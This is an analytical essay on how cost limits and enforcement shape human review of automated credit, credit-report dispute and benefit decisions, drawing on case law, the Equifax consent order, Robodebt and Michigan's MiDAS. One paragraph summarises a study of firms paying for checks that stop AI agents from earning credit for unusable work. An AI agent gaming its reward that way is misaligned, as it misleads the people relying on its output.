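Cheaper automation shouldn't change whether a lender owes a review of a single decision. Suppose an employee used to decide each application at a cost of $20, and software now does it for ten cents. A $10 review used to cost half as much as the decision and now costs a hundred times as much. But it prevents $12 of expected harm in both cases, so the lender still owes it. A manager who compares the review's cost with the decision's cost, rather than with the harm prevented, is making a mistake, though a natural one when both costs are in the same budget.

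The wording of a cost limit could give firms a legal argument for the mistake. If "commercially reasonable" refers to the firm's margins, the same review becomes harder to justify as competition passes the savings from automation on to borrowers and the profit on each loan falls. A $10 review takes a quarter of a $40 profit but two thirds of a $15 profit. Hand's formula compares the burden of a precaution with the injury it might prevent, and does not include the firm's profit.

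When decisions are cheap to make, organisations can also make more of them about small sums. A lender that spends almost nothing on each application can start offering $50 credit lines, where a wrong refusal might cost the applicant $50. Reviewing one of those refusals is worth $1.20, so no sensible rule would require a review that costs $10. Suppose the lender reviews all 10,000 of its larger refusals and adds 90,000 small ones that it doesn't review. The share of refusals reviewed falls to 10 per cent, even though all the larger ones are still reviewed. Any measure of whether review has weakened therefore has to compare decisions of similar importance, or growth in trivial decisions will look like a loss of protection.

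### Common practice becomes the standard

A company required to act reasonably will look at what its competitors do, and courts often look at this too. *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (Gibson, 2008) describes how this can change the law without anyone intending it. A doctor who is nearly sure that a swollen lymph node is only infected orders an ultrasound anyway, for fear of a lawsuit. Other doctors do the same until the ultrasound is ordinary care, and a doctor who wants extra protection from a lawsuit then has to add a biopsy. The standard rises in this example, but Gibson notes that systematic undercompliance would ratchet it down.

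For practice to change a legal duty over time, the law must define that duty by what people actually do, and what they do must differ from what the law currently requires. Gibson imagines a speed limit that is reset each day to the average speed of the previous day's traffic. If drivers always go slightly too fast, the limit keeps rising. A fixed limit of fifty-five would not change even if everyone drove at seventy.

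Gibson, drawing on earlier work by John Calfee and Richard Craswell, also explains which way practice is likely to drift. People do too little under a vague rule when they gain a lot from doing so and will probably escape liability. They do too much when extra care is cheap and they risk a heavy penalty even for lawful conduct. Colorado's duty looks closer to the first situation, because each refused review saves the company money and one thinly staffed office has to catch the violations. Companies bear the burden of proof, which pushes them to do more, but only in the cases that the office takes up.

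Courts defer to custom less than this might suggest. In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast sailed past a safe anchorage and into a gale, and each lost a barge. Neither had a working radio for the weather forecast. Only one company equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner could argue that it had followed normal practice. Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, found it liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that courts must ultimately decide what prudence requires. Fifteen years later, in the barge case, he left open whether custom should determine if a bargee had to be aboard at night.

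Current summaries of American law mostly take the same line. The second of these comes from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers whose restatements influence the courts:

- In ordinary negligence cases, following custom is evidence that a person was not negligent, according to Open Casebook's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*.
- In medicine, where courts have traditionally deferred much more to the profession, the institute's 2024 restatement lets custom inform the standard of care but not determine it, as UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains.

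The phrase "commercially reasonable" has a history more favorable to companies in the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of business law that US states have adopted. The Code applies the phrase to lenders who seize and sell a borrower's collateral. Under the New York State Senate's *Determination of Whether Conduct Was Commercially Reasonable* (2014), a sale qualifies if it conforms to "reasonable commercial practices among dealers" in that kind of property. Lenders know this provision well and might ask for similar treatment of human review. The analogy is weak because used-car buyers will pay dealers less for a bad car, while refused applicants have no similar way to penalize a lender for poor review. A court could also reject a bad custom because the provision requires dealers' practices to be "reasonable."

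In Colorado, AFSA has already argued from existing practice. It told the state that the test for whether software influenced a decision should reflect how lenders actually decide on credit. In high-volume lending, it said, a fixed policy such as a minimum credit score often determines the outcome, rather than an employee's analysis of the case. AFSA was addressing which decisions the act covers, not how much review is reasonable. But the same argument could easily be made about review, because a rule calling for human review would seem out of step with industry practice once lenders had stopped using people.

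### Someone else bears the loss

The $500 in the example is the applicant's loss. The lender also loses money, because it has turned away a customer who would have repaid. Suppose it loses $150 in profit. If the lender counts only this loss, a review by its better reviewers is worth $3.60 to it, so it would not voluntarily pay $10 for one. It would have to bear more than $417 of the loss, over four fifths, before the review was worth the price.

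Gan and Gan found a similar effect on skill. With a mid-range checker, an organisation that bears all the harm from its errors catches half of them when the checker first fails, while one that bears 30 per cent of the harm catches 23 per cent. Catalini and colleagues expect the same problem across the economy, with firms keeping the gains from unchecked automation while others share the risk. They recommend liability rules that make firms pay for that risk.

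However, firms don't always buy too little checking. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who pay for tests that stop AI agents from earning credit for work the firm can't use. If the firms share no common risk, their owners may buy more checking than is best for society, and a small coordinated cut would help. If they do share a risk, checking also makes losses less likely. In the model, moving some money from AI capacity to checking also helps, even where adding more checks alone would not. The model has no counterpart to refused applicants, and much of the damage from a bad agent falls on the firm that runs it. A rule requiring review is less necessary when deployers bear more of the harm from their own errors.

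This pressure exists whether or not a rule mentions cost, and a good cost limit could reduce it. A limit would require more review than the deployer would choose if the deployer had to count the applicant's $500, but not if it could count only its own $150, as it already does in its business calculation. Colorado's draft counts the harm to the consumer, so it is closer to the first kind of limit.

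### Forces that restore review

Under the same formula, a fall in cost can make review required again. If a tool that gathers the documents and marks the disputed entries cuts the cost of a review to $5, the lender must again provide one, even though the weaker reviewers' work is worth only $8. Similarly, in his radio case, Hand stressed that a tug owner could by then buy an adequate radio at small cost, so progress in the technology had created a duty that earlier owners did not have.

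Easier checking may also improve the reviews. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more in checking an AI's output when checking took less effort, or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. In the lender's case, the tool could do some harm and still be worthwhile. At $5 a review, the lender would still owe a review unless detection fell below 25 per cent.

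Review might become much less effective if reviewers come to rely on an automated tool. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two systems can share the same blind spots. A tool that summarises an applicant's file from the same faulty database as the original software would make the review faster but nearly worthless. Colorado's ban on automated help avoids that danger but gives up most of the saving.

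Lawsuits, scandals and regulators raise what an error costs the deployer. The lender that loses $150 on each wrong refusal would have to expect to lose another $267 on each one before it paid for a $10 review by its better reviewers. If only one wrong refusal in a hundred leads to a penalty or settlement, those payments would have to average nearly $27,000. A scandal can have the same effect as many small penalties, since it makes managers revise their estimate of the odds of a penalty all at once, though the effect may fade as the memory does. If penalties are high enough and review is cheap, Gibson's ratchet could turn upwards, with lenders reviewing more than the law requires and their caution becoming the norm.

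### How to tell erosion from a sensible saving

The reversal rate, the number of reviews and the minutes spent on each can't distinguish the two. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar point about programming, where the volume of code that goes through human review doesn't show how thorough the review was or whether it changed any verdict. Even the Colorado Attorney General's August draft, which treats a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful, has no equivalent test for a review that confirms the original decision.

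An independent team could also recheck a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody reviewed, to estimate how often the software is wrong. The deployer could plant known errors in the queue, as Gan and Gan suggest, and count how many its reviewers catch. It would have to include correct files too and record false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

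| What someone measures | If review is eroding | If the saving is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparable decisions reviewed, or minutes per file | Falls | Falls |
| Reversal rate | Often falls | Often falls |
| Errors in a random recheck of all decisions | Steady or rising | Falling in step with the cuts |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | Usually falls; may hold if the cut is only in numbers | Steady |

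Testing with planted errors also takes fewer reviews than tracking the reversal rate. A fall in detection from 60 to 40 per cent would show up fairly clearly with 100 planted errors before the change and 100 after. The corresponding fall in the reversal rate, from 2.4 to 1.6 per cent, could easily be chance even with 1,000 ordinary reviews in each period. Small losses are harder to detect. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases would miss a single period's decline in skill, so a deployer would have to test over longer intervals or pool results across reviewers.

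Even if review has eroded, the written limit may not be the cause. To test this, a researcher would need to compare similar deployers under similar financial pressure, some with a cost limit in their rule and some without, using figures from before and after the limit took effect. If review shrank just as fast where the rule contained no limit, unwritten cost pressure would be the better explanation. If detection and the share of comparable decisions reviewed held steady for several years under a cost limit, while volumes grew and reviewers' pay rose, that would count heavily against the hypothesis.

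## What has happened to human review in consumer credit?

Credit reporting in the United States offers part of that comparison. Its three largest companies have worked under the same cost limit for decades, and since January 2025 one of them has also been under a regulator's order that doesn't apply to the other two. The limit covers disputes about the credit reports that lenders rely on, but not a lender's decision to refuse a loan, which the law treats very differently.

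### Reasons for a refusal

Regulation B, the federal rule on equal credit opportunity, generally gives a lender thirty days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses must send an adverse action notice that either gives its main reasons or explains how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender has to identify what lowered the applicant's score, such as large card balances or a recent missed payment, rather than just say the score was too low. Software can produce the notice as easily as the refusal, and no general federal rule entitles the applicant to have a person review the decision.

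Under federal law alone, the Denver applicant's notice might list an unpaid debt as the reason and name the credit bureau whose report the lender used. She would know roughly where the mistake was, but she would have to dispute it with the bureau.

Lenders do choose to send some applications to people. Underwriting software commonly approves the strongest applications, refuses the weakest and refers the rest to an underwriter, who might ask for payslips or an explanation of a missed payment. The lender sets the boundaries. Suppose it refers everyone who scores between 600 and 680, which is 20,000 of its 100,000 applicants, and an underwriter spends twenty minutes on each. If it starts refusing everyone below 640 automatically, it might halve the referrals and save over 3,300 hours. The software would then refuse 10,000 people whose applications an underwriter would have decided. Regulation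 B doesn't prevent this or require the lender to report it, so such a cut would be unwritten cost pressure, and outsiders would probably never see it.

### Six minutes for an investigation

Credit bureaus collect records of people's debts and payments from lenders and debt collectors, and sell them as credit reports. The three largest in the United States are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a person who finds an error can dispute it, and the bureau must then carry out a "reasonable reinvestigation" free of charge, usually within thirty days. The act doesn't specify that a human must carry out the reinvestigation, but it requires the bureau to "review and consider all relevant information submitted by the consumer", which for most of the act's history only a person could have done.

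The leading case on what "reasonable" means is *Cushman v. Trans Union Corp* (1997), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania. In 1993 somebody, possibly a member of her household, took out three credit cards in the name of Jennifer Cushman, a college student, and ran up about $2,400. She found out when a debt collector called her the next year, and she told TransUnion that the cards weren't hers. A TransUnion clerk phoned two of the card companies and asked whether the name, address and social security number in their files matched those on the credit report. They matched because the thief had used Cushman's real details, and TransUnion left the debts on her report.

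Cushman wrote again, offering sworn statements, and TransUnion repeated the check. When she went to the card companies herself, a Citibank employee compared her handwriting with the application and concluded that the application was fraudulent. TransUnion paid its clerks $7.50 an hour and expected them to complete ten investigations an hour, which comes to six minutes and 75 cents in wages for each.

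TransUnion argued that the act required nothing more. The trial judge agreed, but the appeals court reversed the ruling so that a jury could decide. It held that a reinvestigation "must consist of something more than merely parroting information" from other sources. Whether a bureau must look beyond the company that supplied the information depends on several factors, which the court borrowed from a 1994 case. One is whether the bureau has reason to think the source is unreliable, for instance because the consumer has warned it. Another is the cost of checking, compared with the harm a mistake could do to the consumer.

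The second factor is a cost limit, which judges wrote before legislators did. The version of the act that the Third Circuit quoted told bureaus to reinvestigate "within a reasonable period of time" but did not specify how thoroughly. On paper, the judges' limit is one of the better ones because it counts the consumer's loss as well as the bureau's. It resembles Hand's formula for the barge, with the reliability of the source in place of the error rate. But it leaves out how likely a check is to detect an error, and that was the whole problem in Cushman's case. A phone call to confirm matching details could hardly ever expose a thief who had used the right ones, so it was poor value even at 75 cents. Comparing signatures would have cost more, but it would have exposed the thief.

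### How a dispute becomes a two-digit code

Software later replaced the clerk's phone call. The bureaus jointly own e-OSCAR, which sends disputes to lenders and returns their answers. *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement between Equifax and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, gives the fullest public description of how the system works in practice. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings, which cover the period from October 2017.

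Suppose the Denver applicant had disputed her paid-off debt on Equifax's website during those years.

1. She picks a description of the problem from a menu. The choices cover less than a quarter of the codes Equifax uses internally, and she gets little guidance on which to pick.
2. She uploads the letter confirming that the debt is closed. Equifax's policy required staff to review such documents, but they didn't look at most of the ones that arrived online. If someone did look, they might reject the letter because it showed only part of her account number.
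3. Equifax sends the lender a form through e-OSCAR. It contains one or two numeric codes, perhaps a short note, and any documents she supplied.
4. The lender checks the form against its own records and replies with a two-digit code, meaning that the information is accurate or that Equifax should change or delete it.
5. Equifax's software updates her file to match the reply and generates a letter to her.

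The CFPB described Equifax's exchange with the lender as "almost entirely automated". In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted the lender's answer without any review, and the lender could not explain its answer beyond the code. Some letters to consumers stated both that Equifax had verified the item and that it had deleted it. If a consumer disputed the same item more than twice in ninety days, Equifax presumed the later disputes were frivolous unless the consumer sent new information.

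If a person exercises judgement anywhere in this process, it is at the lender. *Automated Injustice Redux* (Wu, Best and Mancini, 2019), a report for the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reprints testimony about what that can involve. Chrysler Financial sued Gary Sullivan over a debt and lost, but kept reporting the debt to the bureaus. He disputed it twenty-one times. The employee who handled one of the disputes testified that she looked at the account's status, the contract and the application. She did not look at the notes on the account, because that was how the company had trained her. A document was attached to the dispute, but she couldn't remember what it was.

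This is the same check that did not catch the error in Jennifer Cushman's credit report. The lender compares the disputed entry with its own database, which is usually where the entry came from, so a match shows only that the bureau copied the entry correctly.

The cost limit did not protect Equifax from the CFPB, which faulted it for following lenders' answers despite evidence that some lenders were unreliable, and despite "readily available, cost-effective additional measures". In disputes about bankruptcies, for example, Equifax relied on a vendor's automated search even when the consumer had sent documents contradicting it, although the courts' own online records were cheap and easy to consult. The CFPB treated the low cost of further checks as a reason to demand more review, much as Hand had done with the tugs' radios. But the CFPB took more than seven years to act on practices that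 dated from at least 2017.

The penalty was also small compared with the cost of human review. Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month. At six minutes each and an assumed wage of $20 an hour, having a person review every one would cost about $18 million a year. The penalty for the whole period was $15 million. According to NBC New York's *CFPB fines Equifax $15 million for errors on credit reports*, Equifax said it had settled to "turn the page" on a long investigation and had invested more than $1.5 billion in technology and infrastructure over the previous few years.

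### Reforms that didn't last

The National Consumer Law Center had described much the same process in a 2009 report. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of that report, the bureaus' workers did little more than choose a code, and they chose the same four or five codes for over 80 per cent of disputes. They didn't read consumers' documents, phone anyone or use any discretion. The bureaus also failed to send the documents to lenders.

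As late as 2012, the credit bureaus told the CFPB, which had just begun supervising them, that they couldn't forward documents, partly because of "technological limitations". The following year the CFPB warned lenders that they must review everything relevant to a dispute, and at about the same time the bureaus started uploading documents to e-OSCAR. A law that required human review only "if technically feasible", as Colorado's 2024 act did, might well have let the bureaus use this excuse indefinitely.

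State attorneys general went further in 2015. In settlements with New York and a group of 31 states, the bureaus agreed that if they were otherwise going to reject a change a consumer wanted, an agent would review the supporting documents and have discretion to make the change. That is close to meaningful review, and nothing in Wu and colleagues' account suggests that it had a cost limit. The bureaus had until September 2018 to carry out the reforms. Yet the CFPB found that, in a period running until January 2025, Equifax's agents left most online documents unread and, under its system, lenders' answers were rarely questioned. So a duty with no apparent cost limit seems to have worked about as badly as the "reasonable" duty that also applied.

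Staffing figures suggest why. TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items in 2021, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica (2026). That is about 222,000 items per worker, or one every 32 seconds in a 2,000-hour year. Cushman's first investigation covered three accounts, so her clerk had perhaps two minutes for each. The comparison is rough because software presumably settled many of the 38 million items on its own, which would have left workers more time for the others. TransUnion told ProPublica it had since added staff but would not say how many.

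### What the complaint figures show

A consumer who can't resolve a problem with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint and records how the bureau closes it. The bureau reports "relief" if it did something for the consumer, which usually means changing the credit report. The share of complaints that end in relief is somewhat like a reversal rate, and it has varied widely.

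| Year | Complaints ending in relief | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Nearly 25 per cent across the three bureaus | The 2015 state settlements had recently taken full effect |
| 2021 | Under 2 per cent across the three | The bureaus were turning away complaints they suspected third parties had sent |
| 2022–2024 | Higher again; nearly 20 per cent at Experian in 2024 | The CFPB had published a critical report and new guidance |
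| 2025 | Under 1 per cent at Experian; about half the earlier rate at TransUnion by October; no similar fall at Equifax | The CFPB had frozen investigations; Equifax was under its order |

The figures for 2019 and 2021 come from the CFPB, which counted only complaints from people who had already tried to settle the problem with the credit bureau. The later figures come from ProPublica's analysis of CFPB data, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable.

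The CFPB (2023) gave two explanations for the first fall. The bureaus had failed to review most complaints because they suspected, without substantiating it, that a third party was involved. They had also passed some complaints to their own dispute departments without reporting the outcome, so some consumers may have received relief that was not reported. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), in 2022 all three bureaus began responding to the substance of most complaints.

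The second fall followed a change of government. Russell Vought, a White House official, took over the CFPB in February 2025, ordered it to stop nearly all its work and tried to dismiss most of the staff. ProPublica found that in July 2024 the agency had approved an action against TransUnion over its handling of disputes, but never brought it. The law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that the agency also dropped six older cases under the credit reporting rules.

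One important case that survived is the CFPB's lawsuit against Experian, filed on 7 January 2025. It alleges that Experian routinely only forwarded disputes and adopted the answers it received. Experian denies this and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly. According to the CFPB's case summary, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the two sides spent most of the first year arguing over whether the agency had sued in time. The judge refused to dismiss the latest version of the complaint in October 2025 and struck out some of Experian's defenses in January 2026. The two sides were still gathering evidence after that ruling.

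Equifax had about a year to make many of the changes in its order and must comply for five years after that. It may no longer adopt a lender's answer without evaluating it. It must write rules to catch illogical answers, look at a person's earlier disputes before ruling against them a second time, and track lenders that may not be investigating properly, partly by how often they confirm their own data. Software can do much of this. The order requires Equifax to consider all the relevant information, but it doesn't require a person to review every file.

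All three bureaus work under the same act and the same court decisions. They probably also receive a similar mix of good and bad complaints, because a consumer can send one complaint to several companies in a single session. Only the bureau under an order kept its relief rate up in 2025, which suggests that enforcement affects review more than the wording of the rule does. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center draws the same conclusion, telling ProPublica that the bureaus make an effort only because of "a lawsuit or a regulator". She isn't neutral, since her organisation is suing to stop the dismantling of the CFPB, but the figures support her conclusion.

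The inference has two weak points. The order does not mention complaints sent through the CFPB, so Equifax may have kept its relief rate up for some other reason. The bureaus also define relief differently, as the CFPB has acknowledged. The CFPB reported that the three bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.1 million complaints against them in 2025. If each received a third of those and Experian granted almost no relief, the other two must have granted it in about 60% of cases. Differences in care are unlikely to explain a gap that wide, so part of it probably comes from the different definitions.

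### Mass disputes and credit repair firms

The bureaus' explanation is that many complaints are illegitimate. Credit repair firms charge people to challenge negative entries on their credit reports, including accurate ones, and Experian told ProPublica that some firms mislead customers into thinking accurate information can be removed. TransUnion attributed its lower relief rate to a new process that sends third-party complaints to an internal channel if they lack enough documentation. The CFPB now largely agrees with the bureaus, and also blames social media influencers and AI tools.

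Complaints have grown so much that the relief rate could fall sharply without any decline in the quality of review. The CFPB received more than 150,000 complaints about credit reporting in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. Suppose that a quarter of the 2019 complaints, about 37,500, were justified, and that every additional complaint since then has been unjustified. A bureau that reviewed every complaint perfectly would then have granted relief in under 1 per cent of cases in 2025.

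But at least some of the additional complaints must be genuine, because many people have errors to dispute. A 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, which Wu and colleagues cite, found verified errors in the credit reports of one consumer in five, and errors serious enough to affect the price or availability of credit for one in twenty. Wu and colleagues estimate that 208 million people have credit files, so about ten million would have a serious error.

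An increase in junk complaints doesn't fully explain the drop in Experian's relief rate either. Complaints to the CFPB roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so if all the new ones were junk, the rate should have halved, from nearly 20 per cent to about 10. Instead it fell below 1 per cent. The explanation fits TransUnion better, because its rate did roughly halve, but that rate had been fairly steady for several years while complaints were already growing quickly.

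Filtering out junk disputes also gives the bureaus a cheap way to avoid genuine ones. Both the CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the bureaus' methods for spotting third parties were too broad and had led them to dismiss legitimate complaints. The credit report of Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, lists her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan, which cut her score by about 85 points. After two disputes with the bureaus and a complaint to the CFPB, she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she wasn't responsible for the loan. TransUnion replied by postcard that it believed the dispute had not come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026. TransUnion told ProPublica that it can't change information without sufficient documentation and clear instructions from the consumer.

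Sheppard's case also shows how a bureau's failure can make a lender's review ineffective. A loan officer who read her credit report carefully would find a very large debt that three bureaus had verified, and would probably refuse her a loan.

The public may soon know less about how credit bureaus handle disputes. The CFPB has added notices telling people to dispute errors with the bureaus first, and is considering a new way for bureaus to return complaints from people who haven't. The bureaus don't publish how many people get help through their internal systems. Even in the public data, the CFPB found that only Equifax reported any cases in which its first investigation had found an error by the lender, and it is hard to believe that the other two bureaus had none.

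### Decline, or a low level from the start?

The evidence mainly suggests that human review of credit-report disputes was weak from the start. TransUnion's clerks were already doing only nominal review in 1994, before e-OSCAR was involved and before Third Circuit law included a cost test. The human part of the job did shrink afterwards, from making a phone call to choosing a code. Little was lost, because the earlier check rarely caught anything, but the size of the loss is unknown because nobody has measured the bureaus' detection rate in any year.

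Complaint relief fell sharply twice and recovered in between, while the legal standard stayed the same, so the standard can't explain the swings. It might help explain why relief stays low between bursts of enforcement, since a vague word like "reasonable" leaves a regulator or a consumer to prove in each case that the bureau should have done more. In public, the bureaus have defended their practices by pointing to illegitimate disputes, not to the cost of checking legitimate ones, but Liam Hayden, a Chicago lawyer who represents consumers, told ProPublica that "a real, authentic investigation costs money."

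### Europe's right to a human

The GDPR has given European borrowers some protection from automated refusals. A financial company in Hamburg let an algorithm refuse credit card applications from people with demonstrably good credit, with no human involved, and didn't explain properly when some of them asked why. The city's data protection commissioner recently fined it €492,000 for the poor explanations, and would have fined it more if it had not cooperated, according to a law firm's account, Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025). The American equivalent would be a fine for bad adverse action notices, so the case is little evidence of whether regulators will insist on a human reviewer.

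The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers the right to request and obtain human intervention when a lender's assessment of them involves automated processing of personal data. They can get a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and have both the assessment and the decision reviewed. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant about the automated processing and the right to a human assessment. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

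The right applies whenever an assessment "involves" automated processing, so lenders don't have the incentive to add a token human that the word "solely" creates in Article 22 of the GDPR. The directive's article also has no qualifier such as "reasonable" or "commercially reasonable", so a lender can't refuse a review because it would cost too much.

The EU's member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and the rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, so lenders have had hardly any time to build a record under them. The directive doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on a file, so lenders that want to save money will probably shorten reviews unless national law or a regulator sets a minimum. The American bureaus cut investigations to six minutes each when they still employed people to handle them.

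## What happened when benefit agencies and health insurers cut human review?

American benefit agencies have worked under a cost limit since 1976. The limit comes from the Constitution, which forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law. Courts treat benefits that someone already receives as property, so they have to decide how much process the government must pay for before it stops those benefits.

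The leading case concerns Eldridge, who began to receive federal disability benefits in 1968 for chronic anxiety and a bad back. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that he was no better. The agency got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him it thought his disability had ended, and let him respond in writing. His payments stopped after July. He could ask for a hearing before a judge only after that, and claimants who did so waited more than a year for a final decision. He sued, seeking a hearing before any cut-off of benefits, and won in two courts.

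Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote the Supreme Court opinion that reversed those rulings. He set out three factors for a court to weigh:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure takes the benefit away wrongly, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that extra safeguards would require.

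On the first, Powell reasoned that only the wait was at stake, because a claimant who eventually won would get all the missed payments. He accepted that the wait could cause real hardship, but disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on poverty, and the Court had required a full hearing before payments stopped only for welfare. On the second, he thought doctors' written reports were reliable and that a hearing would add little to them. On the third, the two sides' estimates of the extra cost varied widely, and he concluded only that it "would not be insubstantial". He added that cost alone could not settle the question, but also that money spent on protecting undeserving claimants might leave less for deserving ones.

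The factors resemble the terms of Hand's barge formula, but the opinion gives the government more leeway than Hand gave barge owners. A procedure only has to suit typical cases, and courts must give "substantial weight" to officials' good-faith view that their procedures are fair.

Even so, the case only weakly supports the idea that cost limits shrink review. A doctor and a trained evaluator had assessed Eldridge's file, and a federal examiner had checked their conclusion. The Court declined to require another, more expensive review before his benefits were cut off. It didn't consider whether an agency could remove its existing reviewers, as agencies in Australia and Michigan did about forty years later.

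### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services had compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records for years before it automated the work. The overview of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's report (2023), reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the old method. When the records didn't match, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, asked employers for detailed pay information. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment.

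In 2015 the Australian government approved a plan to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. At the old pace, that would have taken officers 43 years. Under the new scheme, which became known as Robodebt, recipients had to go online and explain why the income they had reported differed from their employer's figure. If they didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's total, software spread that total evenly across the fortnights in the period and calculated a debt.

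The averaging produced debts that people didn't owe. A student might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then lose the job and live on benefits until June. The software would assume the student earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and demand money back for the thirteen fortnights in which the student earned nothing. The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so the method was unlawful.

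Cost was an explicit reason for removing the officers. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the commission found that minimizing human involvement was critical to those savings. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website.

In September 2016, the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The department had good reason to expect many inaccurate debts. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the department's analysis in 2014 found that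 just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand, though some of those differences may have been small. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of recipients didn't respond when the department tried to contact them, so it would have to use averaging often.

The officers' limited time had also kept down the number of accusations, though nobody seems to have planned this. Each review took so much time that the department accused only the people it had the best evidence against. Robodebt removed this limit along with the officers' check on each accusation.

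The errors have other explanations. The minister for social services wanted to be seen as a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and officials hid the need for a change in the law from the cabinet. The averaging also produced wrong debts when people were in charge of it. From July 2015, while the website was being built, staff ran a manual version of the scheme and greatly increased the department's use of averaging.

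The department brought back a little human review in 2017, when the responsible minister required a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. Over the next three financial years, it still used averaging in between 52 and 66 per cent of debt calculations. A person who checks that the recipient hasn't replied, and then lets the same calculation go ahead, isn't meaningfully reviewing the case. The share of people who received a letter but ended up with no debt rose from about 20 per cent in late 2016 to about 48 per cent. The manual step may have helped, but the minister changed other parts of the process at the same time.

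Review on request didn't stop the scheme either. Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department corrected those individual cases and otherwise ignored the rulings. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

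Robodebt meets the definition of erosion better than any other case here. Officers used to look at the evidence before the department raised a debt. Software then raised most debts without them, and errors were very common. The expected savings never came, and *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* quotes the commission's estimate that the scheme cost the government A$971 million in total, or about A$565 million net.

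### Michigan's fraud accusations

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using an automated system, MiDAS, in October 2013. According to Charette in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, one aim was to reduce operating costs by eliminating more than 400 workers, about a third of the staff. The old system had required a person to review each accusation of fraud, but MiDAS could accuse and penalise someone without that review. The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold. The agency charged a penalty of 400 per cent on top of the disputed benefits, and its takings rose from around $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year.

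Michigan's agency had a stronger financial incentive than the lender in the cost model, because it made money from wrong accusations until it had to start paying refunds.

People usually quote a 93 per cent error rate for MiDAS, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported after a first, partial check. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying count as 20,965 findings that weren't fraud out of 22,427. After the complete review, the state reported in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it had reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone. If those include the first batch, the state reversed about 74 per cent of the rest.

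The software started another 22,589 cases and then referred them to investigators. The state reversed 44 per cent of the findings in these cases.

These figures don't show what share of the software's mistakes investigators caught, because the state rechecked only cases that had ended in a penalty, which left out anyone an investigator had cleared. Suppose 85 of every 100 accusations that reached investigators were wrong, as in the software-only group, and investigators never cleared a guilty person. For 44 per cent of the remaining findings to be wrong, they must have cleared about 73 of the 85 innocent people, or 86 per cent of them. But if the software sent them stronger cases, of which only 44 in 100 were wrong, they may not have cleared anybody.

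By May 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had rechecked 14,454 of the fraud cases that involved staff. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the reversals. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits, which is the same mistake as in Robodebt. An investigator who accepted averaging as the agency's practice would have confirmed those accusations however long they spent on the file. In another 15 per cent, the agency reversed the decision after contacting the claimant and getting new information, which an investigator with more time might have done in the first place.

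In most of the reversed cases, the state found that people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. It also reversed the wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of those accusations were unproven rather than false. Even so, an accusation of fraud requires proof of intent, which is important when the penalty is 400 per cent.

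Human review clearly shrank, since nearly two thirds of the findings that the state rechecked had involved no person. It is less clear how much worse the results became, because nobody seems to have audited the old system in the same way. Bad data and badly designed notices also contributed to the errors.

### What Dutch reviewers didn't know

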